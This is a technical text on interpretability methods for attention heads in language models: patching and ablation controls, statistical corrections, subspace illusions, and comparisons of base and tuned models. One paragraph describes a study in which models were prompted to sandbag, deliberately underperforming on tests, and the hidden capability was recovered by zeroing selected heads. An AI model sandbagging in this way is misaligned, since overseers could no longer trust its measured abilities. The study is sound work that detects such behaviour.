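Patching or removing a learned set of heads is an intervention, so the resulting change in behaviour is causal. It doesn't follow that the model ordinarily produces its behaviour through these heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* shows that a minimal set that preserves behaviour needs every connection from each AND and ADDER gate but only one from each OR gate, and any one will do. With ten pairs of interchangeable heads, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good minimal sets. An optimiser returns one of them, and which one may depend only on the random seed.

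In the three models, the introspection gate-on masks, trained to produce reports, and the gate-off masks, trained to prevent them, shared 18, 16 and 18 of their 32 heads. Masks chosen at random from the searched layers would share about 5 heads in Qwen and 8 in the other two models, so both searches found some of the same structure. But nearly half the heads in each mask differed. This could reflect redundancy, since the heads that are enough to cause a report needn't be the ones whose loss prevents it. The training also differed, because the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the altered position only while training the gate-on mask. Training several masks for each aim would show how much of the difference comes from the aim and how much from chance.

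Gong and colleagues found a set of heads that did well on one test and poorly on another. In one test, they added different groups of eight heads to an incomplete circuit for the name task and measured how far the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's, where lower is better. In the other, they removed each group from the full model along with the name movers and compared the change in the margin with the change from removing the known backups.

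| Heads added | Difference from the full model's response | Difference from removing the known backups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect after losing the name movers | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Largest growth in effect | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The group in the first row matched the full model's response best, better than a circuit with the documented heads, which scored 0.30. But on the second test, it resembled the known backups less than random heads did. The group chosen by growth resembled them only modestly more than random heads did, so Gong and colleagues' description of a close match is too generous.

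The most informative test of a learned set of heads that supposedly feeds a bottleneck is to remove the set from the otherwise intact model and let every other component respond. If the readout and the behaviour survive, the set is at most one of several routes, like the 122 heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues identified. If the behaviour fails, the researcher can train a second mask that excludes the first set. If this second set works equally well, the first isn't the only one that can produce the behaviour, even though the model depends on it in ordinary runs.

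## Controls that separate a head's causal contribution from correlation

An ablation or a patch shows that changing a head's output changed the model's behaviour, but several explanations of what the head does may fit that result. If patching a head's output from a flight prompt into a colour run makes "Yes" more likely, the head may carry the instruction, the answer, or only a signal that a one-word answer is due. It may also carry nothing relevant, if any disturbance of that size makes common words more likely. Choosing between these explanations requires comparison runs whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

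### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke examined whether four common kinds of evidence about a head agree with one another in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The prompts covered five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each family had 25 prompts and included opposite operations, such as addition and subtraction.

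| Evidence | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the head at every token | The behaviour depends on the head's output |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | Information about the task is available there |
| Same-prompt repair | Zero the head, then restore its own output at some positions | The model needs the output at those positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy the output into a prompt that asks for the opposite operation | The output can change which operation the model performs |

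Quirke calls this an evidence ladder, although passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next. Repair is weaker evidence than it may sound, because restoring a head's output at every position undoes the ablation completely, whatever the head does. So the test only shows at which positions in the text the model depends on the head's output.

Heads passed the first two tests fairly often. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, counting factual questions as a sixth family, zeroing a set of five heads hurt performance on the target family clearly more than on any other. Classifiers trained on the combined outputs of such sets identified the family with 76–93% accuracy. But the strongest directions in a head's output sometimes reflected the wording or the answer rather than the operation.

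### Time arithmetic in Qwen

Zeroing the five heads most important for Qwen's time arithmetic lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, reducing its probability by a factor of about 6.5. The largest loss in any other family was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. The leading head was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. This pattern would be expected if the head helps the model read which operation the prompt asks for.

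For the transfer test, Quirke copied this head's output from a prompt that asks for a later time into one that asks for an earlier time. If the source prompt asks for two hours after 5:00 and the target prompt asks for two hours before, a head that carries "addition" should make the target run favour 7:00 over 3:00. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability.

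But a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target still raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats, so a change of operation can't explain the rise. Impossible times and wrongly formatted answers also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the head's output carries broad context from the source prompt rather than a specific operation. This fits the head's position in the first layer, where it receives only the tokens' starting vectors and so can pass on words such as "after" but not the result of any earlier processing.

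Other heads gave even less sign of transfer. Repair slightly above 100% means that restoring the output more than made up for the damage.

| Model and family | Layer and head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the source's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0, 0 | 82% | +1.209 (same-operation control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
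| Llama, comparison | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8, 1 | 95% | Broad movement, matched by controls |

Two sets of five Mistral heads also failed, bringing the total to eight failures among the heads and sets that are necessary while the model processes the prompt. These failures aren't independent, because they come from only five combinations of model and family, and each set includes a head from the table.

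### What a failed transfer leaves open

A negative result means little unless the test can detect a real effect, so Quirke tried the general approach on states known to carry a task. One was a function vector, a direction that is computed from worked examples and can make a model perform the task without them. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, success was zero with or without the vector.

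In every head transfer, the target prompt already stated its own operation, which made the transfer harder. The only success in that setting came from a two-layer model that Quirke trained on single-digit addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation, and changing that signal switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control of equal size. The other two runs formed no such strong signal, so they couldn't be used to test the method. Even in the successful run, the signal was a direction in the residual stream, not the output of a head.

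A head could also carry the operation and still fail the transfer test. Changing one head's output leaves the target prompt's words in place, so other heads can still deliver the target's operation. The transfer would then require changing several heads at once. Later components might also compensate for the change.

Coverage was incomplete too. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family received the full set of matched controls, and the head transfers lack complete confidence intervals. A later experiment, on sums such as $(a \pm b) \times c$ in Qwen, shows how much an interval can add. Injecting a direction for the inner operation produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The upper end of the 95% interval for zero successes in $n$ trials is

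$$1 - 0.025^{1/n},$$

which gives 10.9% for $n = 32$. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of that direction but not one that works in a twentieth of cases. In one of the two directions for this form of sum, the injection had almost no effect on the output at all, which makes that zero less informative.

The study shows that a head can pass the first three tests without any sign that its output specifies an operation, but it doesn't rule out that some head or group of heads carries one.

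### Matching the control to the rival explanation

A control should remove the property the researcher thinks matters while keeping another suspected cause of the effect in place. If the effect remains, the property wasn't needed to produce it.

| Control | What it keeps the same | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | The number of heads | Changing any few heads has this effect |
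| Random heads from the same layers | The number and depth of heads | The layers matter, not these heads |
| Heads with outputs of similar length | The size of the change | Larger changes do more damage |
| Source prompt with the same answer but another instruction | The answer | The head carries the answer |
| Source prompt with the same instruction but other wording | The instruction | The patch moves wording or general context |
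| The prompt's own activation | Everything | The patching code itself disturbs the model |
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the edit | Any push of this size has the effect |
| New prompts | The chosen heads | The heads fit accidents of the selection prompts |
| An unrelated task that the model can do | The intervention | The intervention damages the model generally |

In the crow example, a useful same-answer prompt would ask whether a crow is a bird, because the right answer is again "Yes" but the instruction isn't about flight. If patching the head's output from this prompt into the colour run raises "Yes" as much as patching in its output from the flight prompt did, there is no evidence that the head carries the flight instruction.

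Quirke reports a case in which this control changed the conclusion. Part of the output of head 15 in Qwen's layer 14 reflects comparisons such as largest and smallest. Injecting the corresponding signal at a later layer raised the source's answer by up to 0.222 nats, and stronger injections had larger effects. This steady increase can be misleading, because prompts with the same answer could produce similar movement. On ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, the injection changed none of its choices.

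#### Matching on size

Random heads are a poor control when the selected heads have unusually large outputs. Suppose the selected heads' outputs have an average length of 10, and zeroing one head raises the loss by 0.40 nats. Randomly chosen heads have an average output length of 3, and zeroing one raises the loss by 0.12 nats. The selected heads look more than three times as important, but the increase per unit of length is 0.04 nats in both groups. A test of whether the selected heads are special should therefore use control heads with output lengths near 10. If too few exist, a regression of loss increase on output length can estimate the expected effect of zeroing a head of that size.

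*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that gave four models an incentive to sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test) by answering wrongly. The researchers selected heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when the model sandbagged, and used three kinds of matched head sets as controls. Zeroing the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than zeroing the average control set did, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

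The controls were heads drawn from the whole model, heads drawn from the same layers, and heads with a similar number of connections. The selected heads beat the average of each control in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping heads. The comparison with heads from the same layers makes depth an unlikely explanation, but none of the controls matched the length of the heads' outputs. The 16 results also aren't independent, because all four grouping methods used the same four models.

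Beating an average is a low bar for any one set of heads. If ten of 20 random sets did better than the selected set and ten did much worse, the selected set could still beat their mean. A stricter comparison counts how many control sets do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of control sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of control sets}}.$$

With 20 sets per control, as in this study, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

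#### Controls that search as hard as the method

The search used to select a set of heads gives it another advantage over a random set. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) includes a control that also involved a search. The researchers studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, on 32 short mathematical word problems. The model wrote out its reasoning in one type of run and answered directly in another. The researchers copied head outputs from the reasoning run into the direct run, at the position just before the answer, and chose the heads that moved the prediction furthest towards the reasoning run.

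For the control, they inserted random vectors instead and, in the same way, chose the heads that moved the prediction furthest. They then zeroed each set of heads. The table shows how many of the 32 problems were solved. Cells with two numbers give results for heads chosen by the distance between whole predictions and for heads chosen by the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

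| Heads zeroed | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen with activations from reasoning | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| Chosen with random vectors | 6 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 9 |
| Random heads | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The targeted sets look more important than random heads in every column, but on equations and direct answers they look only about as important as the heads chosen by random vectors. Dura and colleagues point out that ranking heads by their response to random vectors can select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Such sensitivity could explain most of the damage on these two kinds of prompt.

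The targeted sets did more damage to written reasoning, but the counts are small. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between 0 and 4 correct answers has a p-value of about 0.11, and the difference between 2 and 9 has a p-value of about 0.04. The researchers chose heads separately for each problem and then tested them on that same problem. Testing the heads on new problems would show whether the selection generalises.

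As another control, Dura and colleagues patched in activations from a different problem. The average distance between the patched prediction and the reasoning run's prediction fell from 0.387 to 0.242 with activations from the same problem and to 0.259 with activations from a different one, so most of the shift doesn't depend on the problem's own numbers. The shift could reflect a general signal for reasoning, as they suggest, or a simpler preference for the form that answers take after written reasoning. Recovery of the right answer's lead depended more on the problem, falling from 17.8% with the same problem to 9.6% with a different one. They also report that patching in random vectors failed to reproduce the improvements, so the patching result is stronger than the ablation result.

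#### Damage to other tasks

The choice of outcome measure can make an effect look specific when it isn't. Zeroing Qwen's five arithmetic heads did 0.364 nats of damage on arithmetic and at most 0.051 nats on any other family. But when Quirke scored exact answers on 120 arithmetic prompts, the ablation spoiled 9.2% of them, while damage elsewhere reached 10.0%, mostly on time questions. The main head in this set acted almost entirely at the answer's tokens, so Quirke describes it as supporting the expected answer rather than selecting an operation. Huang's evidence that some heads were specific to copying weakened in a similar way.

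### When a patch creates the signal it seems to reveal

Patching one direction instead of a whole head can introduce a subtler error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change behaviour through a route the model doesn't use on the prompts being studied.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. It is (1, 0) for instruction A and (−1, 0) for instruction B. The first coordinate identifies the instruction perfectly, but no later component uses it. Later components use only the second coordinate, which is zero for both instructions. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying its readout from the A run into the B run:

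$$x' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, although it was zero in both original runs. The output changes, and the direction appears to carry the instruction.

| Copied from the A run into the B run | Resulting state | Coordinate that later layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
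| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The patch combines two coordinates that would do nothing on their own. The first makes the diagonal readout differ between the runs, and the second turns that difference into a change in behaviour. Patching this part of the state changes behaviour even though copying the whole state does not, which is a warning sign.

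On these prompts, every difference in the diagonal readout comes from the first coordinate. A researcher who measured direct writes to the diagonal would therefore credit only heads whose contribution no later component uses. The difference in means avoids this error here because it points along the first coordinate, and patching that direction has no effect. A direction optimised for its effect on behaviour is more likely to lead to this error.

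Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" name task, and also in factual recall. The hidden layer of an MLP is especially vulnerable because it can have many more dimensions than the residual stream it writes to. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the layer's dimensions can't affect the stream. A single head usually has no such dimensions, because it writes from a small space into a much larger one. But some directions the head writes to the residual stream may still not affect later components. Makelov and colleagues also describe a case from the name task where subspace patching finds a direction that agrees with earlier circuit analysis, and they don't reject the method.

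In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A pair of opposing heads illustrates the first objection. Suppose head A writes $s$ and head B writes $-s$ to the same direction, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the instruction. Later layers use the sum, which is 0 in ordinary runs. Copying only A's write from the run with $s = 1$ into the run with $s = -1$ changes the two writes from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), which raises the sum from 0 to 2. Copying both writes leaves the sum at 0. The results follow the same pattern as in the table, because the sum never varies in ordinary runs and the difference between the writes varies but has no effect.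 Yet head A does write $s$, and the model would behave differently without it.

Comparing the patch with a whole-state patch can't by itself distinguish an artefact from two real signals that cancel. A further test is to look for ordinary prompts on which the seemingly dormant coordinate varies. If the behaviour changes with it, the model uses that route at least sometimes. If the coordinate stays constant across a wide range of prompts, a patch that activates it provides little evidence about how the model normally works.

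### Heads that encode a variable and heads that move the output

A head's output can differ reliably between two kinds of prompt without having much influence on the response. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) separated these two properties in three instruction-tuned models. They asked the models mathematics questions, told them to answer without explanation, and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then computed the difference in each head's mean output between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

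Such a direction exists for every head, so it can't identify the heads that matter. To choose heads, Dutta and colleagues estimated how much a typical change along this direction would affect the first token of the response:

$$s_h = u \cdot (W_O^h\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h), \qquad u = \sum_y \big(p_+(y) - p_-(y)\big)\, u_y.$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the head's correctness direction, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The terms $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ are the fractions of correct and incorrect responses that opened with token $y$, and $u_y$ is the token's unembedding vector. The score is the direct logit attribution of a one-standard-deviation change in the head's output along $\theta_h$. A head that perfectly separates correct from incorrect responses still scores zero if its output doesn't favour the tokens that open correct responses.

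They steered the eight highest-scoring heads within a few late layers by adding a multiple of $\sigma_h\theta_h$ to each head's output. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Selected heads, correctness direction | 45.0% |
| Random heads from the same layers, correctness direction | 41.1% |
| Selected heads, random direction of equal size | 39.7% |

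The controls test the choice of heads and the choice of direction separately, and the gain depends on both. But the gain is small, at 4.2 points. The main comparison in the same work gives an unsteered accuracy of 42.4%, which differs from the unsteered accuracy in the controls by 1.6 points, more than a third of the gain.

The results on GSM8K are much clearer. Steering eight heads raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 83.7%, and steering only the best head raised it to 75.1%. Reversing the direction in the selected heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%. This reversal is a stronger control than a random direction because a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise accuracy in one direction and lower it in the other.

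An older method, which steers the heads that best encode a property, lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 to 23.6%. Dutta and colleagues take this as evidence that decodability is a poor guide to where to intervene. But the older method also used directions from trained classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of heads. The random-head control isolates that choice better.

The selected heads' contribution is less certain. Correct responses tended to begin with "To", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. After steering, the model often began with "To" and worked through the problem briefly, and the average response on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens. The heads may therefore influence whether the model writes out its working, rather than whether its calculation is correct. A control that starts the response with "To" and leaves every head unchanged would show how much of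 the gain comes from that opening.

The steering was also very strong, moving the heads by 15.66 standard deviations in Llama and 25.53 in Qwen3-4B in development runs. Ordinary prompts almost never produce such values. The experiment identifies heads that can change the output when steered this strongly, but it doesn't measure how much their normal variation affects correctness. To measure that, researchers could replace each head's value along the direction with its value from another ordinary prompt.

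### Testing a thousand heads

Even a well-designed control produces false positives when a researcher applies it to every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a test at $p < 0.05$ would flag about 51 even if none of them mattered. If 20 heads do matter and the test detects 16 of them, it will also flag about 50 of the other 1,004 by chance, and about three-quarters of the flagged heads will be false positives.

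The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving $0.05/1024 = 0.00005$. It limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it can miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Quirke applied to the later experiments on directions in the residual stream, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported heads. It orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

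$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ heads. With $q = 0.05$ and $m = 1024$, a list of 20 heads requires the twentieth p-value to be at most 0.00098. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

These thresholds affect how many random controls a researcher needs. With 1,000 control draws per head, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no head could pass the Bonferroni threshold. Passing it would take at least 20,479 draws per head. It is often more practical to choose a short list of heads using one set of prompts and test only those heads on another.

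Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts also corrects their effect sizes, which selection inflates. Suppose no head matters and each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.02 nats. The largest of 1,024 independent estimates will typically be about 0.065 nats, but the same head's expected estimate on new prompts is zero. Selection also inflates estimates of real effects, though usually by less.

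The number of prompts also matters. If a head's effect averages 0.2 nats but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error is 0.2 nats with 25 prompts and 0.05 with 400, so 25 prompts are too few to distinguish the average effect from zero. Ten rewordings of one question also provide less evidence than ten different questions, because the head's effects on them are likely to be similar.

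Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that would change with another sample of prompts. They found that effects measured on single inputs had high variance, and that circuits changed when they altered the inputs or the method's settings. Attributions to heads can be unstable in the same way. To check this, a researcher can resample the original prompts with replacement many times and repeat the whole selection on each sample. A head that enters the top ten in 95 of 100 samples is a much safer choice than one that enters in 40, even if both appear in the original list.

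### When more data doesn't settle the answer

Some disagreements remain even with unlimited prompts, because several explanations fit the model equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, different algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

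The experiment used tiny MLPs, so we can't infer from it how many explanations would fit a language model's heads. But it shows that an explanation can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the only one that does. When Nam and colleagues repeated their gate fits, many heads received different labels, which is consistent with the same problem in real language models.

More prompts reduce sampling error, but separating explanations that fit all the existing measurements equally well requires a different kind of test. Suppose two sets of heads each restore instruction-following in a corrupted run. The model may normally use only the first set, with the second as a backup, or it may always use both and add their signals. Recovery scores from this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. To test them, a researcher could weaken the second set by half in an otherwise intact run.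 The readout would stay the same if the second set is a backup and fall if the model adds both signals.

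## Testing whether instruction tuning changed the heads behind a bottleneck

Experiments on an instruction-tuned model can show which heads produce its bottleneck, but not whether instruction tuning gave them that role. The same heads may already play it in the base model. A researcher has to study both models to find out which changes from tuning account for the bottleneck.

In the four-head example, heads A and B write 3.0 and 1.5 to the readout on the clean prompt. Suppose that model is the tuned one, and that the base model gives the following values on the same two prompts:

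| Head | Model | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| A | Tuned | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | Base | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | Tuned | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

On the clean prompt alone, tuning seems to have changed B, whose write rose by 1.2, and left A almost as it was. But B's write rose just as much on the corrupted prompt, so B separates the two instructions no better than before. A separates them by 1.3 more, because tuning lowered what it writes on the corrupted prompt. If the question is how tuning improved the separation, the quantity to compare is

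$$\big(w_h^{\text{clean}} - w_h^{\text{corrupted}}\big)_{\text{tuned}} - \big(w_h^{\text{clean}} - w_h^{\text{corrupted}}\big)_{\text{base}}.$$

If A had also written 3.0 and 0.5 in the base model, it would still be the main source of the separation in the tuned model, but tuning would have contributed nothing to that separation.

### Comparing head rankings

The easiest comparison is to rank the heads of both models by the same method and count how many are near the top of both lists. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

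Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used this approach on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Gemma-3-4B and their instruction-tuned versions. They asked whether tuning "rewires" a behaviour by making new heads important or "gates" it by changing the strength of the same heads. According to the paper, earlier studies of other tasks had found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing set of components for tracking entities, but for arithmetic kept the components and changed the connections between them.

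Their prompts put a false statement in conflict with a fact the model had learned, as in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Context reliance is the fraction of prompts on which the model continues with the false answer. They used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, of which 61–70% were about athletes. They ranked heads by a gradient-based estimate of how much a small change in each head's output would shift the logit difference between the false and true answers. They ranked connections by EAP-IG and compared the top 50.

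| Model pair | Context reliance, base | Context reliance, tuned | Head overlap | Connection overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The tuned models followed the false statement much less often than the base models did. The difference nearly disappeared when the prompt gave the same falsehood in a longer passage with invented supporting details. Context reliance was then at least 0.98 in the base models and 0.88–0.99 in the tuned ones.

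Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. By that rule, the important heads stayed the same in all three pairs, so the researchers concluded that tuning gates the behaviour. Connections overlapped less than heads, but their overlap did not fall below 0.3 in any pair.

Qwen only just meets the standard. Its 0.60 is the average of 0.67 for heads that favour the false answer and 0.54 for heads that favour the true one. For its top 20 heads, the overlap is 0.54 on the short prompts but 0.82 on the longer passages, where the two lists of ten are identical. The overlap for connections depends even more on list length. It is 0.67 in every pair for the top ten connections and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand.

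All these overlaps are far above chance, since two random lists of ten from Llama's 672 heads would share 0.15 heads on average. But tuning starts from the base model's weights, so overlap above chance is expected. A better comparison would rank the same model's heads twice, on separate halves of the prompts. If those rankings overlap by only 0.7, a base-to-tuned overlap of 0.67 is no evidence that tuning changed the list. If they overlap perfectly, the same 0.67 means that tuning replaced two of the top ten heads.

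### Do the shared heads explain the change in behaviour?

Pandere and colleagues tested whether the selected heads affect the answer by intervening on the five heads that most favoured each answer in each model. They separately amplified each group's outputs, replaced them with averages, and set them to zero. Context reliance moved in the predicted direction in all 36 cases (six interventions in each of six models). They report a binomial probability of about $2^{-36}$, which would be right only if the 36 outcomes were independent.

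The outcomes aren't independent, because zeroing a set of heads is similar to replacing its output with averages, and amplifying it is roughly the opposite of both. Counting each of the 12 sets once gives a probability of 1 in 4,096. Since a base model and its tuned version share most of these heads, six may be a fairer count, which gives 1 in 64.

The comparison with random heads is stronger evidence. In all six models, replacing the five heads that favour the false answer with averages lowered context reliance more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the upper half of the network. For the heads that favour the true answer, this held in four of the six models. With only ten random sets, however, the smallest possible p-value in any one model is 1/11, or about 0.09.

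The same intervention had a smaller effect in the tuned models, partly because of a floor effect. A model that follows the false statement on 26% of prompts can't lose more than 26 percentage points. Dividing each fall by the starting value gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Fall, base | Share of starting reliance | Fall, tuned | Share of starting reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.31 | 46% | 0.10 | 38% |
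| Qwen | 0.41 | 64% | 0.12 | 55% |
| Gemma | 0.83 | 95% | 0.34 | 92% |

Proportionally, the heads matter nearly as much after tuning as before, which supports the claim that the same heads are still in use. However, measuring the logit difference between the two answers would have shown this without a floor effect.

Path patching adds little to the evidence from the gradient scores. Pandere and colleagues applied it to 20 heads per model, ten favouring each answer, and report rank correlations of 0.62–0.85 with the gradient scores. The p-values for the individual models range from 0.10 to 0.42. A correlation of 0.62 across 20 heads would ordinarily have a p-value below 0.01, so these values apparently come from a stricter test. Caution is justified because the list combines two groups with opposite effects. If the correlation uses signed scores, two methods that agreed on which answer each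 head favours but ranked the heads within each group at random would still have an average correlation of 0.75.

The experiments show that tuning largely preserved the set of important heads. They don't show that changes in those heads caused the fall in context reliance. Pandere and colleagues measured each head's role by

$$S = \frac{\text{pull to the false answer} - \text{pull to the true answer}}{|\text{pull to the false answer}| + |\text{pull to the true answer}|},$$

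which runs from −1 to 1. Two or three heads per pair changed sides. The average change was −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma, which is tiny beside the change in behaviour and has the wrong sign in Qwen. The index also can't detect a change in strength, since a head that doubled both pulls would keep the same value. The fall in reliance could come from MLPs, or from earlier layers that changed what these heads read. Copying the heads' outputs from the tuned model into the base model would test this, but the researchers leave cross-model patching to future work.

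They also argue that tools developed on base models should transfer to tuned ones. The overlap supports reusing a shortlist of heads, but effect sizes and steering directions would have to be measured again in the tuned model.

### Instructions and examples use different heads

A ranking also depends on how the prompt presents the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that give ten worked examples, using about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in base and tuned models.

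For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, while the model processed an uninformative prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. When the task was presented through examples, the uninformative prompt had shuffled answers. When it was presented through an instruction, the uninformative prompt began with random tokens, ordinary text or an instruction for another task, matched for length and probability. For each format, they listed the 20 heads with the largest average effects.

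The two lists shared 7 of 20 heads in both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and 4 of 20 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. These are Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11, which would count as rewiring under the rule in *Rewired or Gated?*. The methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but changing the prompt format within one model can evidently change a list of heads at least as much as tuning does. Because base models follow instructions poorly, a researcher might give the base model examples and the tuned model instructions, and could then mistake the effect of the format for an effect of tuning.

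The average effect of the top 20 heads was also 2.2 to 4.8 times larger for examples than for instructions in these four models. In the tuned 8B model, the 20 instruction heads each raised the right answer's probability by only 0.7 percentage points on average, so a bottleneck that carries an instruction may depend on small contributions from many heads.

Tuning changed where the instruction heads were. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found only with examples, but in the tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Tuning did not make the heads shared by both formats respond more similarly to the two formats. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning adds another way of inferring the task and leaves the heads used for examples largely unchanged.

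The function vectors, each the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on a task, can be taken from one model and added to another to compare the two. On prompts that didn't specify the task, instruction vectors from tuned models substantially raised the accuracy of three base models, nearly to the level the same vectors produced in the tuned versions. These base models could therefore use a signal that they didn't produce as well themselves. In the Llama-3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Within the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors extracted after each training stage became more effective with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference optimisation, but barely changed with the final reinforcement learning.

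### Copying a head's output from one model to the other

Cross-model activation patching tests the change in a single head. The researcher gives both models exactly the same tokens and saves the head's output in the tuned model. They then run the base model with that output in place of its own and let the later layers recompute. With $r$ as the readout, the share of the change that the head reproduces is

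$$\frac{r_{\text{base, head from tuned}} - r_{\text{base}}}{r_{\text{tuned}} - r_{\text{base}}}.$$

Copying a head's output from the base model into the tuned model tests whether the tuned model's readout depends on the change in that head. Unlike in ordinary patching, the two runs use the same prompt but different models.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The originals were already chat models, so the experiment shows how to compare two checkpoints but not what instruction tuning does to a base model. The models were trained with the template's reasoning mode switched off. The eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems still rose from 0.17 to 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the original in reasoning mode. The researchers suspected that training had partly reactivated that mode.

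To measure this, they computed the vector $v$ from the original model's average state without reasoning mode to its average state with it, on the same text. If $\delta$ is the change in the average state after training, the activation shift is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that training moved the state as far along $v$ as reasoning mode does. The largest model reached 0.56 at its middle layer.

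Using prewritten responses, they then copied one head at a time from the trained model into the original and divided the resulting $\alpha$ by the trained model's $\alpha$. They ranked the heads on 30 responses and measured the top ten again on 60 others.

| Model | Top head | Share of the shift, first 30 responses | Share of the shift, other 60 | Sum over all patched heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
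| Qwen3-8B | Layer 18, head 19 | 44% | 44% | 250% |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 18, head 19 | 37% | 37% | 170% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 19, head 13 | 54% | 56% | −40% |

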